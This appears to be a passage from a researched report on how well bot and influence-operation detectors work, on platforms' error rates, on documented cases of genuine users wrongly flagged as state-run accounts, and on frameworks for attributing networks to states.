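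Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians whom Botometer had flagged and found one plausible case of automation, a politician whose Facebook posts also went out on Twitter. Botometer's makers had suggested that the politicians might really have automated their accounts, but most of the other 26 had hardly tweeted. Scores also changed over the three months. In that time, 7.4 per cent of the German politicians were on both sides of the cut-off at least once, so whether a study counted them as bots could depend on the day it ran.

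Two other critics checked hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots and found no bots among them. Most of the accounts clearly belonged to people using Twitter in ordinary ways. The critics also noticed that in May 2019 Botometer's false-positive rate on members of Congress had fallen from 47 per cent to 0.4 per cent, possibly because its makers had added those accounts to the training data. That would correct the politicians' scores without showing that the tool had improved on other people.

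Botometer's makers, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, defended the tool in *Botometer 101* (2022). They accused some critics of choosing small sets of accounts on which it made many errors to discredit the whole field. They reported that a newer version separated bots from humans almost perfectly on its own labelled data, and said that routine upgrades would deal with new kinds of account. They are right that a few hand-picked sets cannot measure a tool's average error. But a tool that performs poorly on members of parliament is unlikely to do better on anonymous users, and the newer version's near-perfect result came from data similar to its training data.

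Yang and colleagues also warned users not to read a raw score of 0.7 as a 70 per cent chance that an account is a bot. To estimate that chance, they offered a second number, which combines the score with an assumed share of bots. In their example, 10 per cent of the accounts above a certain score are human. They call this a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, but it is the share of flags that are wrong. In the worked case, the false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent but 85 per cent of flags are wrong, so a reader who confuses the two will be badly misled.

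Walsh's *Study finds bot detection software isn't as accurate as it seems* reports that MIT researchers got 99 per cent accuracy when they ran an off-the-shelf model on a standard set of labelled accounts, but that models trained on one dataset often did little better than guessing on another. On many of the datasets, a very simple rule, such as checking whether an account had ever liked a tweet, did about as well as complex software. The high scores came from the way people had collected the data, for example by taking accounts from a few hashtags, so they are little evidence of how well a model detects bots in general.

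### Newer detectors

In recent tests, accuracy still varies widely between operations. Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine state operations. On average, the best variant ranked an operation account above an ordinary one about 75% of the time. It did so 100% of the time for a Venezuelan operation and 97% for the Cuban one, but 34% for one of the Iranian operations, which is worse than chance.

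The test was also easier than real use. Its filters left out accounts that had shared too little to compare, which removed about half of the operation accounts and almost all of the ordinary ones. That left about 4,900 operation accounts and 5,000 ordinary ones, so an account picked at random would belong to an operation about half the time, compared with one time in 5,000 on the platform in the worked case.

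Bot detection has seen a similar split. Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, combined evidence from an account's text, profile, behaviour and connections, and achieved a higher F1 score than the earlier detectors they compared. Their detector scored 0.88 on a 2020 benchmark but only 0.60 on the larger one that replaced it in 2022. The problem predates language models. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) describes a 2017 benchmark which showed that older classifiers did much worse on spambots engineered to look human.

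### What a score of 90 per cent means

A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 90 per cent of the accounts it scores at 90 per cent are the kind it is looking for. To test this, researchers group accounts by score, compare each group's average score with the share that are targets, and average the gaps. Qian and colleagues found an average gap of 0.26 when they averaged their detectors' raw scores. They then rescaled each detector's scores by fitting a curve with two adjustable numbers to labelled accounts they had set aside, which cut the gap to 0.09.

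The rescaling barely changed how the system ranked accounts, but it moved the best cut-off for calling an account a bot from 0.68 to 0.18. A raw score of about 0.7, which looks fairly confident, had therefore meant something closer to a one-in-five chance that the account was a bot. Other detectors are more crudely overconfident. *Certainly Bot Or Not?* (2025) plotted the probabilities that two of them produced, and most were close to 0 or 1, even for accounts the detectors had misclassified.

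Calibration also depends on the mix of accounts used to measure it. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the accounts are state-run, and it gives an account a score of 90 per cent. That score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. On the platform with 20,000 state-run accounts among 100 million, the odds that the account is state-run become 9 to 4,999, a probability of 0.18 per cent.

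A platform that knows its base rate can calculate a correction for this, but platforms often don't know it. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* describes a recent detector that relies partly on a language model. In place of a calculated correction, the model's instructions include the sentence "IO accounts are rare."

A new campaign causes a harder problem, because its accounts behave differently and the likelihood ratio itself changes. This happened in the tests where detectors trained on one state's accounts did badly on another's, and rescaling on old labels would not have fixed them. Tian and Rizoiu offer a partial warning by measuring, without labels, how much two groups of accounts differ in their posting behaviour. The more the groups differed, the worse a detector trained on one tended to do on the other, with a rank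 correlation of −0.58 (−1 would be a perfect relationship). A platform could use this measure to decide which new networks most need human investigators, but could not convert it into an error rate.

In training, Tian and Rizoiu's detector lost two points for missing an operation account and one for flagging a genuine one. Whether that weighting is right depends on what happens to the people flagged, but a detector's users ought to know that it reflects someone's judgement about which mistake is worse.

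### One bad link

Coordination detectors judge accounts by their links, so an error about one account can spread to others. Suppose an account has something in common with 200 others, and each pair has a 1 per cent chance of looking suspicious by accident. If these errors are independent, the account has an 87 per cent chance of at least one suspicious link. Silva and colleagues compared scoring an account by its single most suspicious link with scoring it by all its links together. Using all the links did better on average, and raised the ranking score from 0.72 to 0.88 on an operation from the United Arab Emirates. The single link did better on the Iranian operation, where most of their methods failed.

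The damage is greater when a platform acts on whole clusters. In the gas-terminal town, a low cut-off put Ana and Carla in one cluster because Ben had links to both, although the two women had almost nothing in common. Suppose the consultant's 40 fake accounts repost the association's photograph to look local, and Ben reposts one of them in return. If the software joins the two groups because of Ben's repost and the platform removes the cluster, it takes down 40 fake accounts and 50 residents' accounts, a precision of 44 per cent.

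Links of this kind are common because operators borrow genuine material. One of the networks that Meta tied to ANO Dialog in 2026 repeatedly boosted authentic news articles that suited its aims. A cluster's boundaries also depend partly on the software. When Mannocci and colleagues ran two standard clustering algorithms on the same data, the choice of algorithm strongly affected which coordinated communities they found.

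Meta also removes accounts and Pages "connected to networks we took down in the past". That makes sense against operators who keep coming back, but any network taken down by mistake can become the starting point for new searches. If investigators follow a chain of five connections and each is 90 per cent likely to be sound, the chance that all five are sound is 59 per cent. Requiring separate evidence against each account, as Meta did in its Moldova case, protects against this.

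### What companies measure, and what they could

A platform can estimate its precision, the share of its past decisions that were correct, by having reviewers judge a random sample of them afresh. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes this procedure for posts and other content the company has acted on. Sometimes two people review an item and a third settles disagreements, and Meta reports the result as a 95 per cent confidence interval. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake.

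The company also publishes a much more flattering figure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced in one quarter of 2025. Both figures can be accurate. In the worked case, the 99,980 wrong flags are also 0.1 per cent of all accounts, but they are 85 per cent of all flags, and the second percentage will matter more to someone who has just lost an account.

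According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects what eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. These are the percentages for five of them.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
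|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 96 | 52 |
| Instagram | 100 | 97 | 73 |
| TikTok | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 |
| X | 98.8 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| YouTube (not including ads) | 98.9 | 86.4 | 0.15 |

By YouTube's figures, its software caught 15 of every 10,000 items that broke the rules, yet it was 98.9 per cent accurate because nearly all items followed the rules. A detector that flags nobody can be highly accurate for the same reason. TikTok's recall of 93.8 per cent may also be misleading, because Social Media Today reports the same number as the share of violating content on which TikTok's systems acted without human review. If TikTok calculated recall that way, the figure leaves out violating videos that nobody found.

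Errors can differ greatly between languages, as Botometer's did. The EU requires platforms to report these measures for each of its 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram did so, while X covered seven languages and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country.

None of these figures separates influence operations from nudity, spam and everything else that platforms remove. Meta's threat reports give the number of accounts in a network, the number of people who followed it and often what it spent on advertising, but the case studies don't estimate how many of the removed accounts were genuine.

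In the worked case, a platform could estimate precision by auditing a random sample of 400 of the 117,980 flags. If 60 proved to be state-run, the estimate would be 15 per cent, give or take about 3.5 points. The sample should also include some unflagged accounts, so that reviewers don't know which ones the software flagged. Botometer's critics observed that people who expect to see many bots label ordinary users as bots. The platform should draw whole networks as well as single accounts, because members of a network tend to be rightly or wrongly flagged together, and 20 accounts from one cluster provide little more information than one.

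Random audits are much worse at finding the accounts a detector missed. The 2,000 state-run accounts it missed are about one in 50,000 unflagged accounts, so a random sample of 10,000 of these would probably contain none. A platform could check more of the accounts that scored just below the cut-off, or plant test accounts and count how many the detector finds.

Meta would hardly need to sample its published takedowns. One network it linked to the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations company, had ten Facebook accounts, seven Pages and four Instagram accounts. A second team that had not seen the first team's conclusions could recheck all 21, and Meta could publish how many that team would not have removed.

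## What has happened when real people were flagged?

Without such rechecks, wrongful flags usually come to light because the person flagged complained loudly enough or someone published a company's internal emails. The known cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often flags are wrong, but they show which of the five claims failed each time, what the people affected heard about it, and who corrected the error.

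### A real protest with a fake organiser

In July 2018, activists in Washington were planning a protest against a white supremacist rally due on 12 August. A year earlier, at the rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, a man had driven a car into protesters and killed a woman. The activists organised much of the protest through a Facebook event called "No Unite the Right 2 – DC". A Page named Resisters had created the event, and five genuine Pages were co-hosts. According to The Outline, real local groups had done most of the planning since the event was created.

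Facebook found the Resisters Page through two small links to the Internet Research Agency. An Agency account that Facebook had disabled in 2017 had once shared one of the Page's events, and an Agency account had been an administrator of the Page for seven minutes. A senior Facebook official called the seven minutes "interesting but not determinative", according to MPR News' *Facebook says it removed pages involved in deceptive political influence campaign* (2018). The people behind the network also used internet phone services and VPNs, which conceal where a user is connecting from. HuffPost points out that activists commonly do the same, because white supremacists publish their personal details.

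On 31 July Facebook removed Resisters with the rest of its network and deleted the event. Facebook may well have been right that someone behind Resisters was hiding who they were. Brendan Orsinger, a local organiser who had agreed to help run the Page, came to suspect that one of his contacts there, a woman called Mary, was invented, though he said many of the others were real activists. But the event's other hosts were not hiding who they were, and Facebook had not said that a state was responsible. In Gleicher's announcement, Alex Stamos, the chief security officer, wrote that the links to the Agency were not enough on their own, since genuine political groups had interacted with its posts too. Several news outlets still portrayed the protesters as pawns of a Russian operation. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that took the organisers' side, had to correct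 its article to make clear that Facebook had blamed no country.

The night before Facebook removed the event page, one of its employees emailed the hosts to arrange a talk about "an event you are listed as a host of". The email did not mention any suspicion or any plan to delete the page, and several activists took it for spam or phishing. At least one organiser later received a fuller explanation and an offer to help promote a new event page. The new page soon had more than 1,500 people attending or interested, about half as many as the old one. But the accusation persisted, and Dylan Petrohilos, one of the organisers, said they were spending their time on press calls asking, "So, are you Russia?"

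In 2010, Facebook removed an Egyptian protest page because its administrator was using a false name. After NGOs intervened, the company restored the page on condition that another administrator took over. EFF (2018) describes this as a better solution. The Washington event already had five genuine co-hosts who could have taken over.

### Bans without a reason

At the end of May 2020 Facebook disabled the accounts of dozens of Tunisians. Local organisations listed more than 60 disabled accounts, which belonged to journalists, activists, the musician Bendir Man and many private people with few followers. Facebook did not say what signal it had acted on. It told the Guardian that "a technical error" had removed a small number of profiles. On 5 June it announced that it had removed 446 Pages, 182 accounts and 209 Instagram accounts that it had linked to UReputation, a Tunisian public relations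 firm. Researchers had found UReputation trying to influence elections in several African countries.

Access Now's *Transparency required* (2020) presumes that the people on the list were caught up in the clean-up, but ARTICLE 19's *Tunisia* (2020) says the connection is unclear. The timing makes a connection plausible. If there was one, Facebook was wrong to think that these people were hiding who they were. Radyoon, a web radio station whose page disappeared, had been broadcasting since 2012. Deena Abdelwahed, a Tunisian musician living in France, had a contract with an international label that covered her social media presence.

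Facebook told users in Tunisia whose accounts it had deactivated only that they were "not eligible" to use Facebook and that the decision was final. Some sent in identity documents and still lost their appeals. Others got their accounts back through people they knew. Access Now's *Rights groups to Facebook on Tunisia's "disappeared" accounts* (2020) reports that 20 accounts came back within a day without any message. The total reached 28 after Access Now's helpline and IWatch, a Tunisian watchdog with a direct line to Facebook, took up the cases. In Meshkal's *Facebook Deactivates Accounts of Bloggers, Journalists, Artists*, Benoit Delmas, a French journalist based in Tunisia, says his account returned within "five to seven minutes" of his newspaper asking Facebook's French office for comment. A nightclub manager in Sousse opened a new Instagram account and lost it after three days. A later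 letter published by WITNESS says that Facebook had still not restored the accounts of Tunisian artists and musicians.

Musicians just emerging from lockdown lost work as a result. One collective lost a page with 14,000 subscribers a week before its label's first release. Zahra, a Mozilla fellow who collected their accounts, noticed that Facebook said it had shared its findings with law enforcement, and asked what it had told the police about the musicians. Access Now adds that a takedown in Egypt in September 2019 disabled the accounts of an activist, an artist and a journalist.

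In 2019 Twitter had made a similar mistake with people who had more to fear. Days before the thirtieth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown, it suspended many critics of the Chinese government. Activists said there were hundreds, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2019), while a human rights worker cited in Business Standard's *Twitter suspends accounts of many China activists* put the number at more than 100, including lawyers and students. Twitter had flagged the accounts in a routine sweep for spam, inauthentic behaviour and ban evasion. It denied that the Chinese authorities had reported them, in a statement quoted in B&T's *Twitter Slammed For Removing Anti-China Accounts On Eve Of Tiananmen Square Anniversary*.

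Twitter mistakenly treated these people's genuine accounts as inauthentic, but it did not accuse them of working for a state. It maintained that a significant proportion of the accounts it suspended that week had broken its rules. It was challenging 8 to 10 million accounts a week, so an error rate of one in 10,000 would have affected 800 to 1,000 genuine users every week. In an apology quoted by The Next Web, Twitter admitted "false positives", promised to overturn any errors and reminded users that they could appeal.

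### Lists drawn up from public data

In May 2020 the U.S. State Department's Global Engagement Center announced that it had found a network of inauthentic Twitter accounts whose links to the Chinese Communist Party were "highly probable". Its head, Lea Gabrielle, explained the method in the department's *Briefing With Special Envoy Lea Gabrielle* (2020). Her analysts looked at the most recent followers of 36 accounts belonging to Chinese embassies and foreign ministry officials. Since March, these accounts had been gaining more than 720 newly created followers a day, up from about 30. Two foreign ministry accounts shared 3,423 of their latest 10,000 followers. Some followers followed embassies as far apart as Manila and Ottawa, and most of the follower accounts were created during business hours in Beijing.

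These were good reasons to look further. But China's diplomats would have gained followers anyway during a pandemic that began there, and a foreign correspondent covering it might well follow embassies on several continents. Gabrielle did not compare the figures with the followers of other countries' diplomats, so it is hard to tell how unusual they were.

The Center gave Twitter more than 5,000 of the accounts. CNN's *Twitter disputes State Department claims China coordinated coronavirus disinformation accounts* reports that Twitter's initial review found that they included numerous government bodies, NGOs and journalists, as well as accounts that had opposed Chinese positions. The claims that those accounts were hiding and that China was behind them were both wrong. The department replied that it had supplied a small sample from nearly 250,000 accounts, that it expected some authentic accounts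 in any sample, and that it stood by its analysis. This doesn't help its case much, because if the sample was representative and, say, a tenth of it was genuine, about 25,000 accounts in the full set would be genuine too.

The list became public through the Twitter Files' *New Knowledge, the Global Engagement Center, and State-Sponsored Blacklists* (2023), a thread based on Twitter's internal emails. According to the thread, the list had 5,500 names, including several Western government accounts and at least three CNN employees based abroad. Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, called the list "a total crock". The thread is openly hostile to the Center and includes a warning that a third party prepared the material, so some may be missing. Twitter had told CNN much the same in 2020, so the main finding doesn't depend on the thread. Neither source gives the share of the list that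 was wrong.

The Twitter Files also describe a list with a similar fault. In June 2021 an analyst at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab sent Twitter about 40,000 accounts that the lab's researchers suspected of belonging to paid staff or volunteers of the BJP, India's ruling party. Many belonged to Americans with no connection to India. Roth checked a number of them and wrote that "virtually all appear to be real people". Graham Brookie, the lab's director, later said it had not published the research because it lacked confidence in the findings. But the lab had already given the names to Twitter, which could have suspended the accounts.

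Reporters relied on another list that they could not see. From August 2017 to December 2018 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank, ran a dashboard called Hamilton 68. It showed what more than 600 Twitter accounts were promoting, and the Alliance described the accounts as linked, "wittingly or unwittingly", to Russian influence activities. An algorithm had picked influential accounts from networks that engaged with Russian state media and influence operations. The team did not review every account and kept the names secret.

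Twitter reconstructed the list from the dashboard's requests for data. Matt Taibbi's Racket News reports that it contained 644 accounts, 36 of them registered in Russia. Operators can disguise where they register, so that figure isn't conclusive. But Twitter's staff looked at the accounts and judged that most belonged to legitimate people, largely in the United States, Canada and Britain. Roth wrote that there was "not good evidence" that any of the pro-Trump accounts were Russian.

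News stories based on the dashboard often described its accounts as Russian bots, implying that they were in Russia and directed by its government. The Alliance says it did not claim that either was true of every account. While the dashboard was running, the German Marshall Fund's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* explained that it included "patriotic" users unconnected to the Russian government and people whom such users had influenced. That weakens Taibbi's charge that the project was a scam. But it also means that someone could be on the list for sincerely holding and often repeating an opinion, and nobody outside the project could check how many such people there were.

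Those people heard nothing until Taibbi began contacting them in 2023. One was a Chicago lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution. Roth had wanted to tell the Alliance that Twitter would publish the list if the Alliance didn't, but colleagues urged caution and the company only warned reporters off privately. The Alliance retired the dashboard in December 2018, partly as a result of talks with Twitter, and its replacement tracks only openly official or state-backed accounts.

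### Named in a government briefing

In April 2018, weeks after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury, British officials briefed journalists on Russian propaganda and named two Twitter accounts, @Ian56789 and @Partisangirl. @Ian56789 had posted about 100 times a day for 12 days and used a photo of the model David Gandy as its profile picture. Al-bab's *How "Ian56" keeps the false flags flying on Twitter* (2018) suggests that the picture, the number of posts and the account's pro-Russian views may together have misled officials.

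Independent experts had made the same judgement with more care. Mother Jones' *A Murder Plot, a Twitter Mob, and the Strange Unmasking* describes how Ben Nimmo, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, concluded that "Ian" was probably part of a Kremlin troll operation. His best clue was that the account posted heavily in the 24 hours after the Russian opposition leader Boris Nemtsov was murdered in 2015, when the Internet Research Agency was running its own campaign about the murder. But anyone who constantly defended Russia online would probably have posted about Nemtsov that day, so the clue added little to what Nimmo already knew about the account's views. VOA, the American government-funded broadcaster, reported that experts thought a Russian had invented "Ian".

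Then Sky News found Ian Shilling, a retired British IT project manager. He was neither automated nor Russian, and he denied any link to the Russian government. The claims that he was Russian and directed by a state had failed, but two lesser claims were partly true. He was using another man's photo, and he told the BBC that a couple of people he talked to privately sometimes asked him to retweet them.

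Twitter had temporarily suspended Shilling's account. Eight days after publishing *Russia spread fake news via Twitter bots after Salisbury poisoning* (2018), the Guardian replaced "bot" with "account" for both users, but kept "Twitter bots" in the headline. Government sources conceded to Channel 4 News that the accounts were not bots and denied having called them bots, but still described them as suspicious and part of a broader disinformation campaign. Both accounts are hard to defend because they had posted offensive conspiracy theories. But once the accusation changed from "bot" to "suspicious", Shilling had no way to disprove it. Nimmo still regarded him as "a systematic pro-Kremlin troll", but said the case was a reminder that certainty is impossible even when all the signs are there.

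### Fake accounts, wrong country

Platforms can also get the country wrong, even with private data. In October 2018 Twitter published an archive of 3,841 accounts it tied to the Internet Research Agency. Four months later it withdrew 228 of them because it now believed a different network in Venezuela had run them. Both groups had used the same relatively obscure phone provider to create accounts, which was one of the signals that misled Twitter, according to The Moscow Times' *Twitter Says Troll Accounts Linked to Russia Were Actually Venezuelan* (2019).

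The accounts were manipulative, so the first three claims held and no genuine user lost an account as a result. But the mix-up misled people who relied on the data. In 2018 the US Senate Intelligence Committee had shown a chart of a surge in the Agency's tweets in 2017. Bloomberg had reported that stories copied from one partisan website made up as much as 95 per cent of the Agency's English-language tweets that October. Researchers at Clemson University, who kept their own database of the Agency's activity, said that the correction undercut both findings and that there had been no surge.

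Twitter corrected itself in this case by adding a note to its original announcement. In June 2019 it reattributed another 33 accounts, saying that a commercial entity in Venezuela seemed to have operated them. It had also become more cautious by January 2019, when it published 418 accounts that mostly appeared to come from Russia and behaved like the Agency's, but declined to attribute them definitively to the Agency.

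### Networks that ran too long

Platforms have also left real operations running for months or years. Thirteen Russian-run Facebook pages promoted about 130 rallies in the United States and reached 126 million Americans, according to the Benton Institute's *How Unwitting Americans Encountered Russian Operatives Online*. The Daily Beast's *Twitter* (2018) reports that more than 677,000 American users engaged with fake Russian accounts on Twitter. James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence, argues that Russia's efforts decided the 2016 election, since the margin was fewer than 80,000 votes across three states. With so few votes needed, a little influence would have been enough, but the margin doesn't show that the posts changed that many votes.

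The Washington network also lasted a long time, from March 2017, when its first Page was created, until Facebook removed it in July 2018. By then its Pages had attracted more than 290,000 followers. One of the leads was an Agency account that Facebook had disabled in 2017. UReputation's network stayed up until June 2020, after the presidential elections in Tunisia and Togo that it had tried to influence, but before the one in Côte d'Ivoire.

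China's pandemic propaganda is the best argument for listening to outsiders. The Spamouflage network became more active in late January 2020 and peaked in March, and researchers at Graphika and Bellingcat flagged its return, according to Interaksyon's *Twitter takes down Beijing-backed influence operation pushing COVID-19 messages*. Twitter removed the network in June, when it announced that it had taken down 23,750 accounts tied to China, according to Sebenius's *Twitter removes more than 32,000 propaganda accounts* (2020). A month earlier, Twitter had disputed the State Department's list. The department was right that such an operation existed, but the removal does not show that its list had identified the operation.

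Catching operations sooner can mean flagging more real people like Shilling. In 2018 Joshua Geltzer, a former US counterterrorism official, suggested that Twitter hold back posts that matched the behaviour of known Kremlin accounts until an employee had checked them. He argued that this would only delay speech. Shilling's posts had matched that behaviour well enough to convince an experienced analyst, so they would probably have been among the first held back.

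### Where the errors came from

In most of these cases, somebody acted on or published a much larger claim than the evidence supported. People make errors by association when they treat signs of contact, such as common followers, similar links or seven minutes as an administrator, as proof of membership. In its June 2019 post, Twitter warned that the public signals outsiders use, such as stated location, content, posting frequency and accounts followed, cannot definitively tie an account to a state. Twitter had an interest in saying so, since it kept the better data to itself. Still, its staff recognized the flaws in the 5,500 names, the 40,000 names and Hamilton 68. They also misread the significance of a phone provider, and outsiders spotted the return of Spamouflage months before Twitter removed it.

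Signs of concealment, such as the use of encrypted messaging, are especially risky evidence because dissidents, reporters and anti-fascist organisers also use such tools to protect themselves. The Twitter Files describe a Global Engagement Center request to review 499 accounts as foreign disinformation, for reasons that included using the encrypted messaging app Signal.

Almost nobody could contest a flag while it still mattered. The people on the lists did not know they were on them, and the Tunisians received a final decision without a reason. Help came from a journalist, an NGO with a contact inside the company, or a platform that kept investigating.

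Facebook removed the Resisters Page without naming a state, so a stricter test for naming one would not have kept it online. Stamos wrote that enforcing the rules did not require knowing who had broken them. The harm came from deleting the event along with the Page. Facebook could have suspended Resisters and asked the five co-hosts who was running the protest, which was still more than a week away.

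## What evidence ties a network to a state?

Facebook could remove the Resisters Page without knowing who had set it up. Naming a state takes more evidence, and several organisations now gather it using the Information Influence Attribution Framework. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) proposed the first version after reviewing 59 published reports. Only 19 made an attribution of their own. Another 26 repeated someone else's, and ten did so and added some evidence. Most relied on platforms that did not share their technical data.

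*A Framework for Attribution of Information Influence Operations* (Palmertz, Isaksson and Pamment, 2025) updated the attribution method, and *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) tested it on campaigns about Ukraine. Microsoft, the EU's diplomatic service and the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future have all drawn on the method, according to *Attribution of Information Influence Operations* (Palmertz, 2025).

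The framework sorts evidence by type and by who holds it.

| | Anyone can find it | A company holds it | An intelligence service holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical (traces of equipment and money) | Who registered a website | Login addresses, devices, payments | Intercepted messages |
| Behavioural (how the accounts act) | Who reposts whom, and how fast | Activity in closed groups, attempts to dodge security checks | Messages or money trails between the operators |
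| Contextual (what they post, when, and who benefits) | Arguments, language, timing | Resemblance to networks removed earlier | Secret assessments of a government's aims |

### What the evidence is worth

Much of the technical evidence that outsiders can see is also found on ordinary sites. Smith and colleagues examined fondfbr.ru, the site that first published a false story about Ukraine deporting children to Spain. Its owner had registered it as a "Private Person" through a cheap Russian registrar. It shared a server address with about 1,700 other sites and used free security certificates, renewed every 90 days. Smith and colleagues concede that each of these signs can be innocent, but argue that together they increase confidence. The combination adds very little, because the signs are not independent. Anyone in Russia setting up a cheap website would probably end up with all four. A more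 useful clue was already public. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Internet Research Agency, also set up the foundation behind the site.

Another of their examples is much stronger. After the EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in 2022, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, looked for replacement sites. It counted a site as part of RT's network only if at least two technical signs matched, such as a shared server address and the same Google Analytics ID, which means the sites send their visitor data to one account. Anyone can copy an ID from a page's code, but RT's own Twitter accounts were also promoting at least one of the new addresses. Because RT is openly a state broadcaster, linking the sites to RT left little more to establish before linking them to the state.

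Companies see payments and logins, though a VPN can disguise where a login comes from. Smith and colleagues rate financial records as the strongest evidence and the hardest to obtain. A payment from a ministry has few innocent explanations, but a payment in roubles does not by itself tie a network to the Russian state.

Intelligence services may see the state's orders, but the public usually gets only the conclusion. Pamment and Smith note that 40 per cent of the 448 pages of the Mueller report, on Russian interference in the 2016 US election, contain redactions. The section on influence operations had 46 per cent of its content redacted, more than any other section.

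Behavioural evidence often has an ordinary explanation too. One April, at least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets ran a false story about Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers attacking each other. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, credited the story to the Telegram channel of the propagandist Andrey Marochko, but TASS, another state agency, had published it before he did. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign of central coordination. It may be, but Marochko could also have called TASS before he posted. Three outlets published the same text and picture at the same moment, but sites that republish agency copy automatically do that too. The agencies' state ownership is better evidence of a state link than their timing.

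Contextual evidence is the most common kind. Pamment and Smith found analysis of political context in 83 per cent of the reports they reviewed, and analysis of the posts' arguments in the same share. They consider it the hardest kind to study because it depends so much on interpretation. In September 2023, for example, a woman in a video said that as an intern at Cartier she had helped Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, spend $1.1 million. The Italian news site Open found that she was a student from St Petersburg with no ties to the company. That exposes a fraud and connects it to a Russian city, but it doesn't show who asked her to make the video. Asking who benefits doesn't establish who is responsible either. If the gas terminal never opens, a foreign gas exporter benefits, but so do the residents and perhaps a rival port.

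The framework adds a legal and ethical check on whether to publish an attribution, separate from whether it is true. An investigator weighs the risk of a libel suit, people's privacy, reprisals and whether naming someone is proportionate. Smith and colleagues suggest that an analyst might not name a person in the EU who spreads pro-Kremlin messages, but might if the person had direct links to a Russian company. Politics can also decide what is published. In April 2020 the EU's diplomatic service reportedly softened a report on Covid-19 disinformation after pressure from Beijing. A government's silence is therefore poor evidence that no state was involved.

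### False flags

Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) describes false-flag efforts as campaigns or personas that one country designs to look as if they share another's background and motives. By that definition, the Internet Research Agency's fake Tennessee Republicans were a false flag, but the Agency did not want anyone to investigate them. A network is much harder to attribute if its operators want investigators to find it and blame a third country.

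Suppose the company building the gas terminal wants to discredit the residents. It could pay someone to run 40 accounts that attack the terminal in clumsy English, post during Moscow office hours, share RT's articles and use a phone provider that appeared in an old Russian case. None of this costs much, and investigators have relied on clues like these before. Asking who benefits would make Russia look even more responsible, because it sells gas. Pamment and Smith warn that this question can mislead for that reason. A shared phone provider had already misled Twitter over the Venezuelan accounts, though nobody is known to have been trying to fool it.

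Investigators can estimate how much each clue would cost to fake and whether the operators expected anyone to see it. A hashtag costs nothing and is meant to be seen, while three years of salary payments are expensive and the operators would normally hide them. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires US intelligence analysts to identify and assess plausible alternative explanations and to say what new evidence would change their judgement. An attribution that never mentions a possible false flag omits one of those alternatives. Nobody knows how often false flags succeed, because the successful ones are counted under the wrong country.

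### Degrees of state involvement

Even when a network is traced to the right country, "state-backed" can describe very different degrees of government involvement. Smith and colleagues borrow a ten-step scale that Jason Healey, a specialist in cyber conflict, devised for cyberattacks. The first two steps cover governments that try to stop an attack from their territory, whether or not they can. The other eight steps fit influence operations better than these two, which fit badly because lying online is often legal and a democracy may be unable to prevent it without restricting speech.

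| Step | What the state does | What an investigator needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Knows, and takes no action | That officials knew and chose to leave it alone |
| Encouraged | Supports, as a matter of policy, people it does not control | Officials endorsing or repeating the campaign's claims |
| Shaped | Gives some help to people who stay in control | Informal dealings with officials, such as letters or shared board seats; claims that change when the official line does |
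| Coordinated | Coordinates outsiders and helps them, often in secret | Shared information, contracts or technical support |
| Ordered | Has outsiders run the operation for it | Direct command, with substantial money or technical help |
| Rogue-conducted | Officials run it without their government's approval | Officials' involvement, and the lack of approval |
| Executed, integrated | Runs it with its own staff and resources | Direct government control |

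At the levels "encouraged", "shaped" and "coordinated", the state promotes the operation without commanding it. A network is therefore state-run only from "ordered" upwards, except when rogue officials act without their government's approval. The Chinese contractor that OpenAI named in June 2026 could belong at "shaped", "coordinated" or "ordered".

The evidence for the lower steps is mostly public, but contracts and orders are kept in private files, so outside investigators tend to find evidence that an enthusiast would also produce. Ian Shilling, a retired British project manager whom officials named in 2018, posted claims that Russian officials were also making. If his posts changed when Moscow's line did, he could simply have been following the Russian media. He would have met several of the public tests for "encouraged", and one for "shaped", without ever speaking to an official.

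Some trackers do not distinguish groups that work for a government from groups that are only aligned with one. The *Methodology* for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's database of Russian, Chinese and Iranian interference counts a group as state-sponsored if it acts for a government, at its direction or "in material alignment with" it. The last criterion could cover a group that no government had ever contacted.

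### The corruption case

Smith and colleagues tested the whole method on a campaign about corruption in Ukraine. Their data came from *How Russian Propaganda Speculates on the Topic of Corruption in Ukraine* (2024), a study by the Centre for Strategic Communications and Information Security, a Ukrainian government body that also co-published the 2026 report. With Osavul, a company that makes monitoring software, the centre collected more than 130,000 messages about corruption from the second half of 2023. It identified 86 incidents, which it defined as groups of at least six messages that pushed the same view or described an event in similar terms. It counted 462 sources with direct Russian affiliation, 418 from earlier information operations and 223 bots.

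Smith and colleagues graded the technical evidence moderate to high, and the behavioural and contextual evidence high. They concluded with high confidence, "≥80%", that Russia's involvement was "state-shaped to state-coordinated". They acknowledged that they had no evidence of payments or contracts, and that some of the people spreading the messages were unwitting or had no link to a state.

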